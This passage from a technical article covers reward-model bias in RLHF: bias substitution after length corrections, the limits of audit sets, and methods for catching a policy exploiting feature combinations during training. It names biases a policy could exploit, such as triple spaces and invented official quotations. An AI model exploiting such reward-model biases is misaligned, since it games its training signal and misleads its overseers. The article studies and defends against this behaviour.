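Suppose the reference policy hedges more in long answers. On some prompt, 30% of its answers are short and confident, 20% short and hedged, 20% long and confident, and 30% long and hedged. Suppose 70% of its long answers and 40% of its short ones are correct, whether hedged or not. We then train it with β = 0.5 on a score that deducts 0.5 points for a long answer and depends on nothing else.

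Training multiplies the weight of every long answer by exp(−1), or 0.37. The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 55%, and accuracy falls from 55% to 48%. Confidence rises only because short answers were already more confident than long ones. An additive score that gives no reward for confidence can therefore produce the same pattern as in the GRPO experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues' own theory contains the same result. They model features as normally distributed quantities with variances of 1 and let the reward model's score be a·length + b·confidence + w·quality. If the correlation between length and confidence in the reference policy is ρ, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated, removing the length term changes the trained policy's average confidence by

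−ρa / β.

The change in confidence doesn't depend on b, the size of the reward for confidence. If longer answers are less confident, ρ is negative and removing a positive length bonus raises confidence, even if b is zero. In this model, the rise comes from a correlation in the reference policy, though it looks like optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence.

An interaction could also cause the shift. Suppose all four combinations of long and confident are equally likely at first, and the reward model gives one point to an answer that is long, confident or both. The contrast is −1, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. With β = 0.5, training makes 64% of answers confident. If the developer deducts one point for length, the share rises to 81%, because only short, confident answers now keep a net point. Under an additive score with the same starting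 mix, a length penalty would leave the share of confident answers unchanged.

The published averages can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing how often length and confidence occur together under λ = 0 and λ = 8 wouldn't help either. The penalty is additive, so at the optimum it doesn't change their odds ratio on any prompt. Comparing the policy before RLHF with any of the trained policies would be informative.

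A reward built from separate parts can produce a comparable side effect. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the responses and lowered the other two scores, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as competition between objectives.

### What an audit set cannot distinguish

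Lamparth and colleagues also prove that you can't tell from tests on a fixed audit set whether a correction will succeed. The proof uses the additive model with a = b = w = 1 and takes quality alone as the true reward. Only the reference policy changes, while the audit set, the reward model and the correction, which removes the length term, stay the same. The table shows how the correction affects the trained policy when β = 0.5. The proof allows a range of correlations between length and quality for the third policy, and the table uses 0.2.

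| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Overcorrection |

Every test on the audit set gives the same result in all four cases, even if the auditor knows each response's true reward. To predict whether the correction would help, the auditor needs to know which features occur together in the responses of the policy being trained. Knowing the exact scoring formula, including that it has no interactions, is not enough.

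The term "bias substitution" is broader than it sounds, because Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction. In the third row, the correction makes the policy less confident, although the reward model rewards confidence. Changing the first correlation to −0.5 would make confidence rise by the same amount, so the proof doesn't depend on counting both directions.

The proof also requires an audit set that differs from the reference policy's own responses. If the two match and β is known, an auditor can weight each response by exp(r/β) and estimate the outcome without training anything. The estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces, as in the example with one response in 400.

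The theorem shows that audit scores can fail completely, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N and 0.61 under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another RLHF algorithm. Accuracy was therefore a useful but far from decisive predictor, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

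An interaction also makes the size of the correction depend on the audit set. In this section's first example, the average effect of A is 0.2 plus the share of responses that have B. This is 0.3 if 10% of the audit set has B, 0.7 if half does, and 1.1 in the trained policy's responses, 88% of which have B. Subtracting 0.3 points for A and retraining would still leave 73% of responses with both features. Subtracting 0.7 would leave 59%. Neither correction changes c, so the shift in the log odds ratio remains 2.

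Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate this dependence with curvature instead of an interaction. They add a squared length term to the score and vary only the average length in the audit set. The correction improves true reward with one audit set and reduces it with another.

### Corrections that passed an audit and failed in selection

Lamparth and colleagues found a practical example with best-of-64. They tested a correction published by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve to reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it. On general instructions, the correction worked as measured by the correlation between length and reward pooled across prompts, which fell in average size from 0.32 to 0.04 over five reward models.

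However, best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On school mathematics problems it rose from 0.08 to 0.10. All four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter responses to general instructions and longer ones to mathematics problems. With AllenAI's model, the accuracy of the selected mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

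This failure can also occur without interactions between features. If some prompts have both longer responses and higher scores, a curve of score against length fitted across prompts will include that difference, and subtracting the curve will distort comparisons between responses to the same prompt. An interaction between length and the prompt would make the problem worse, because no single curve would be right for every prompt.

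### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in reward models or in preference training. None of the papers reported enough to establish that its method improved true reward in an optimised policy without changing other unwanted features.

- In five cases, true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 tests, including one of the five reward models on which they tested Fein and colleagues' projection.
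- Twelve papers reported better results from an optimised policy but did not track enough other features. They include ODIN and Zhao and colleagues' curved length correction.
- The remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the effect on an optimised policy. ArmoRM is one of them.

No paper measured the optimised policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. A few tracked length, and one also tracked refusals.

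The corrections may have worked, since the survey shows only that the evidence is missing. Its standard for complete success is also strict, because it allows no other unwanted feature to change in either direction. When features are correlated, almost any effective length correction will change something else. For example, a method that improved quality and slightly reduced flattery would count only as a success with a side effect.

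### Whether training has exploited a combination

None of the training runs described here shows a policy exploiting a combination of features beyond their separate effects. To show that, a study would need to report how often two features occur together on the same prompt, before and after training. Lamparth and colleagues report averages for each measure instead.

The fall in AUC from 0.72 to 0.65 comes closest, since it concerns the relationship between two features, confidence and correctness. But the AUC is pooled over 1,000 different questions, and an additive bonus for confidence can lower a pooled AUC. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct and 90% confident, and half are hard, with 10% correct and 10% confident. Within each group, confidence is unrelated to correctness. The pooled AUC is still 0.82, because most confident answers are to easy questions,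 which are usually answered correctly. An additive bonus that multiplies the odds of confidence by nine makes 99% of easy answers and 50% of hard answers confident, which lowers the pooled AUC to 0.70.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit only a reward model's length bias became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit only sycophancy wrote longer responses. The reward model's internal activations for the two exploits were nearly identical. This is evidence that the features are linked, but the link could come from a correlation in the policy's responses or a shared direction in the reward model, without an interaction.

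Leng and colleagues deliberately put an interaction between confidence and quality into the reward, but their policies did not reliably become better at giving more confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

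## Detecting exploitation of interactions during training

A developer can check whether training is exploiting a combination of features by examining checkpoints, the copies of the policy saved during RLHF. Given a list of features, the developer can count how often two of them occur together, compare scores with an additive forecast, or rescore edited responses. The first two checks follow from theory, so the figures below for them are calculations, not experimental results. Two published methods that have been tested on reward models need no list of features, but neither tests for combinations.

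### Counting combinations at each checkpoint

At the RLHF optimum, an interaction contrast of c shifts the log odds ratio of two features by c/β on each prompt, while an additive score leaves it unchanged. To measure this shift, a developer collects several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint. A program or a language model then labels each response for features A and B. The Mantel-Haenszel formula, a standard tool in medical statistics, combines the counts without mixing prompts:

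odds ratio = sum of (both × neither / n) ÷ sum of (A only × B only / n).

Each sum runs over the prompts, and n is the number of responses to a prompt. Pooling all the responses first could cause a false alarm, as in the earlier example where the pooled log odds ratio rose by 0.77 without any interaction.

The standard error of the log odds ratio is approximately

√(1/both + 1/A only + 1/B only + 1/neither),

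using the total counts. With 100 responses in each combination, it is 0.2. The difference between a checkpoint and an equally well measured reference policy has a standard error of 0.28, so a change of more than 0.55 would raise an alarm for a single pair at the 5% level. With β = 0.5, that corresponds to a contrast of 0.28 points at the optimum, and early checkpoints will show only part of the shift. Responses to the same prompt may resemble each other, so resampling whole prompts gives a safer standard error.

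A correlation coefficient is a worse signal because it changes when the features merely become more common. In the table below, A and B tend to occur together in the reference policy's responses. Training then multiplies the odds of each feature by the same factor, as separate bonuses would.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Correlation | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 84.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.33 | 2.23 |
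| Factor of 3 | 53.8% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 23.1% | 0.49 | 2.23 |
| Factor of 20 | 4.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 83.2% | 0.34 | 2.23 |

The correlation rises and then falls, although the score has no interaction. The log odds ratio stays the same.

The odds ratio works poorly when one of the four combinations is rare. If A and B each appear independently in 5% of the reference policy's responses, a sample of 400 contains about one response with both, and the standard error is about 1. A developer would need roughly 40,000 reference responses to get 100 with both features, but would have to collect them only once per reference policy. Late in training, the other three combinations can become too rare for comparison, for example if 99.9% of responses have both features.

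False alarms can also come from a third feature. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are long. Lists and headings each appear in 80% of long responses and 20% of short ones, and are independent among responses of similar length. Their overall log odds ratio is 1.51 because both are correlated with length. If a flat length bonus makes 90% of responses long, the log odds ratio drops to 0.82, which could look like a negative interaction between lists and headings. Computing the odds ratio separately for long and short responses would avoid this mistake.

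Labelling errors can also cause a false alarm. If the labeller gets each feature wrong 10% of the time, the measured log odds ratio in the first two rows of the table rises by 0.52, from 0.77 to 1.29, even though the true value is constant. That increase almost reaches the alarm threshold. Differences in how much scores vary within each combination can also shift the odds ratio, as the previous section explained. An alarm is therefore a reason to test the reward model directly.

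### Comparing scores with an additive forecast

The second check tests whether an additive model keeps predicting the reward model's scores during training. Before training, the developer fits this additive model to the scores of the reference policy's responses, using their named features and a separate constant for each prompt. The constants are needed because the reward model's scores include an arbitrary offset for each prompt. At each checkpoint, the developer uses the fitted model, with the same constants, to predict the scores of new responses to the same prompts, then compares the predictions with the actual scores. If the score is additive in the listed features and the fit is good, the error should stay about as small as it was on reference responses held out from fitting, so a clear rise is a warning sign.

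This check works best for rare combinations, where the odds ratio is weakest. For example, the earlier score gives 0.2 points for each feature and another point for having both. If each feature starts in 5% of responses, the additive model's root-mean-square error is 0.05 points on the reference policy's responses. The error rises to 0.18 after training with β = 0.5 and to 0.90 with β = 0.1, because the combination was so rare in the data used to fit the additive model that it barely affected the fit.

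If all four combinations are equally common at first, however, the typical error never rises, because the best additive fit is wrong by 0.25 points on every response. It is too low for responses with both features or neither and too high for the rest. Training changes the mix of responses, so the average of actual minus predicted scores rises from 0 to 0.18 with β = 0.5. A developer should therefore track that average as well.

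Curvature in a single feature's effect can raise the error even when features don't interact. Suppose the reference policy writes responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the length bonus stops growing at 300. A straight line fitted to these responses will overestimate the score of a 500-word response. A spline fits the curve better between 100 and 300 words, but it can't reliably predict scores for longer responses.

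A feature missing from the additive model has a similar effect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that putting triple spaces between words raised a Skywork reward model's score by an average of 0.41 points on one batch of questions about politics. If a policy learned to add these spaces, an additive model without a spacing feature would underestimate the scores of the policy's responses, even if the bonus for spacing were constant.

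The developer can also refit the additive model at each checkpoint and check whether its coefficients change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that when a score is linear in the listed features, regression recovers the same coefficients from any varied enough set of responses, whereas an interaction makes the coefficients depend on the set. In the example with four equally common combinations, the coefficient of A is 0.70 before training and 0.90 afterwards. Curved effects of single features and features missing from the list can also change the coefficients. To tell these causes apart, the developer can add curves to the model first, then a product term for each pair of features, and check which addition removes the error on new responses.

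### Editing the current policy's responses

A more direct test is to take responses from the current checkpoint, rewrite each one in all four combinations of the two suspect features, and score the four versions. The average interaction contrast then measures the interaction in the kind of response the policy now writes. An audit done before training might miss an interaction that appears only in such responses.

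A nonzero contrast isn't necessarily a problem, since the desired ranking of hedged and plain answers requires one. The test therefore needs an independent measure of quality. Wang and colleagues call an attribute a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score but a language model judge prefers the version without it. This criterion can be applied to B separately in responses with and without A. The interaction is harmful if A increases the reward for adding B while the judge still prefers responses without B. If A also makes B more valuable to the judge, the interaction may be useful.

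The judge can share the reward model's biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, language model judges chose the sycophantic response far more often than people did. Correctness is a better standard for questions with known answers, and human raters should check a sample of the rest.

Wang and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how reliable the edits would be. The researchers used three rewriting models from different companies, so that one model's habits would not determine the result, and told each to make minimal changes. For 16 of the 17 attributes, more than 90% of rewrites contained the requested attribute. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullets, at 77%. In most cases, a language model shown examples of the original and rewritten responses could identify what had changed.

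But they checked only the addition of attributes. Most of the original responses lacked the attribute, so they served as the versions without it. When a policy has exploited a combination of features, most of its responses already have both, and the rewriter must remove them. If removal leaves awkward gaps, the reward model may penalise them, making the contrast wrong. Removing the features and then restoring them, as in RATE's double rewrites, would make the versions more comparable. Human readers should still check some of the rewrites.

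### Reconstructing the reward from the policy's behaviour

The remaining methods can suggest features that nobody listed. IR³, by Beigi and colleagues, needs only responses from the policy before and after RLHF. It reconstructs a reward from these responses and splits that reward into contributions from internal features.

To find the features responsible for reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues use about 100 to 500 responses already labelled as hacked. For each internal feature, they compute

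(average contribution on hacked responses − average on ordinary responses) / standard deviation on ordinary responses.

They flag a feature if this number exceeds 2 and the feature raises the reward on hacked responses. To check that the flagged features are not flukes, they repeat the calculation on about 1,000 random sets of ordinary responses and correct for the number of features tested. A new response's hacking score is the total contribution of the flagged features.

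The detector was tested in three settings. In the first, the policy optimised an imperfect reward while a separate reward measured true quality. The other two involved excessive length and excessive caution. The table gives the detector's AUC for separating hacked responses from others.

| Setting | Flagged features | Reward being optimised | Simple rule for the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
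| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

IR³ did best in every setting, though it had labelled examples of the relevant kind of hacking to learn from. Beigi and colleagues say its precision exceeds 90%, but their detection results don't give precision at any threshold. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.78 to 0.84.

The labelled examples could cause false alarms. If the overcautious responses all came from questions about medicines, a feature that activates on medical vocabulary could pass the test, because the comparison sets come from ordinary responses on all topics. Building the comparison sets from ordinary responses to the same prompts would reduce this risk.

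IR³ can't yet detect exploitation during training. Beigi and colleagues describe it as a tool for use after RLHF and call integrating it into training an open challenge. Running it at every checkpoint would also require many responses, because the reconstructed reward is less accurate with fewer contrasting pairs. Its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.89 with 50,000 pairs and 0.79 with 5,000.

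Beigi and colleagues also did not test for combinations. IR³ checks internal features one at a time and gives each a fixed weight. It could flag a combination if a single internal feature represented it, as with the "correct and plain" feature in the earlier example. But if two separate features were both unusually active in hacked responses, it would flag both whether or not they interacted.

The reconstructed reward could still help with the test on edited responses. In theory, it estimates the logarithm of the factor by which RLHF changed each response's probability, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in the interaction contrast. Even a developer without access to the original reward model could therefore score four edited versions with the reconstructed reward to estimate how far training had favoured the combination.

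### Searching for biases automatically

Wang and colleagues search the reward model for biases without training a policy. They wrote 20 topics, such as questions about invented events, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model then proposed attributes that seemed more common in high-scoring answers. A rewriter added each proposed attribute to existing answers, and the reward model and a judge compared the versions with and without it. The most promising attributes served as starting points for new variations.

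The triple spaces came from this process. One sampled response contained a typo, which led to the proposal "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". Such errors lowered the reward model's score, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it further. The variation after that, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91 points, and the search then settled on triple spaces. None of the sampled responses that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces, so examining the samples alone would not have revealed this bias. Five rounds of search also found more than a single large round did with the same number of candidates, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

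Before accepting an attribute, Wang and colleagues tested it on new prompts with three rewriters and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. They then removed duplicates and attributes that people would not consider undesirable. This left 17 attributes from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 passed a final test on further prompts. The attribute descriptions can be too narrow. For example, the search found a bias towards quotations attributed to officials, but when they tested invented details in general, these also raised the score, by 2.52 points, while the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

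To see what their search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards answers that opened with words like "Sure" or used headings or lists. The first step of the search often proposed the right attribute, even when the planted bias was small compared with other variation in the scores. It did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share didn't, so a rare combination would be easy to miss. Sampling answers from the current checkpoint, rather than from six unrelated models, would improve the chance of finding a combination once training had made it more common. It would also focus the search on biases that the policy has learned, which is useful because they caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

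Searching one topic at a time can reveal interactions between a feature and the prompt. In a separate check of known formatting biases, the reward model gave responses with lists much higher scores on how-to questions but not on a broad mixture of prompts. Combinations of response features are harder to find because the instructions specify single ("atomic") attributes. A developer could ask for pairs instead, but would still need scores for each feature alone, because a large effect from adding both would not prove an interaction.

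### Testing a correction on more than one policy

Developers also need to monitor for bias substitution after correcting a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected model for best-of-N or a short RLHF run, starting from at least two reference policies of different lineages, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

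Lamparth and colleagues also recommend reporting the overall size of the scores before and after the correction, because a correction can change the effective β. They suggest using a margin based on the standard error to decide whether a feature has changed. They don't adjust for testing several features, because they would rather have false alarms than miss a harmful side effect. With three independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%.

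They acknowledge that averages can miss some changes. Suppose each of the four combinations of features A and B starts out in 25% of responses. After training, 40% of responses have both features, 40% have neither, 10% have only A and 10% have only B. Each feature still appears in half of the responses, but the log odds ratio has risen from 0 to 2.77. Adding joint counts to their recommended measurements would catch this change. Even then, a good result would apply only to the features the developer measured.

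### A monitoring procedure

These methods can be combined so that cheap checks run often and expensive ones run only after an alarm.

1. Before training, choose about six features, such as length, formatting, stated confidence, agreement with the user, refusal and correctness. Six features make 15 pairs. Fix the definitions, including the cutoff for a "long" response, and check a sample of the labels by hand.
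2. Collect responses from the reference policy on a fixed set of prompts. Record the 15 log odds ratios and fit the additive model. Collect more responses for any pair with a nearly empty combination.
3. At about five checkpoints, repeat the counts on the same prompts and measure the additive model's error. Track the average of each feature too.
4. Select up to three pairs with the clearest changes in odds ratio or the largest additive errors. Rewrite current responses to new prompts in all four combinations, score them, and check quality independently.
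5. If a harmful interaction is confirmed, pause training and correct the reward model. Test the correction on a second policy as well. If the additive error has risen but no listed pair explains it, run an automated search on the current responses.

Fifteen pairs at five checkpoints make 75 tests of the odds ratio. At the 5% level, about four would give false alarms if nothing had changed. A Bonferroni correction would require a change of 3.4 standard errors, or 0.96 with 100 responses per combination, and would miss many real interactions. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Beigi and colleagues use for their internal features, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/75. That test and all those before it count as alarms. If the tests are independent, the procedure keeps the expected share of alarms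 that are false at or below 5%.

The edited responses in step 4 provide a second test on new data, so a Bonferroni correction for three pairs is enough. The contrast must then exceed 2.4 standard errors. If contrasts vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, 200 prompts can confirm an average contrast of about 0.34 points. The developer should choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts until the result is significant would raise the false alarm rate.

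A developer can also test the alarms by planting a known interaction, much as Wang and colleagues planted biases to test their search. One short training run would use the additive model's predictions as the reward, and a second would add a bonus to that reward whenever two chosen features occurred together. The second run should trigger an alarm for that pair. Any alarm in the first run would be false, since its reward has no interactions between the listed features.
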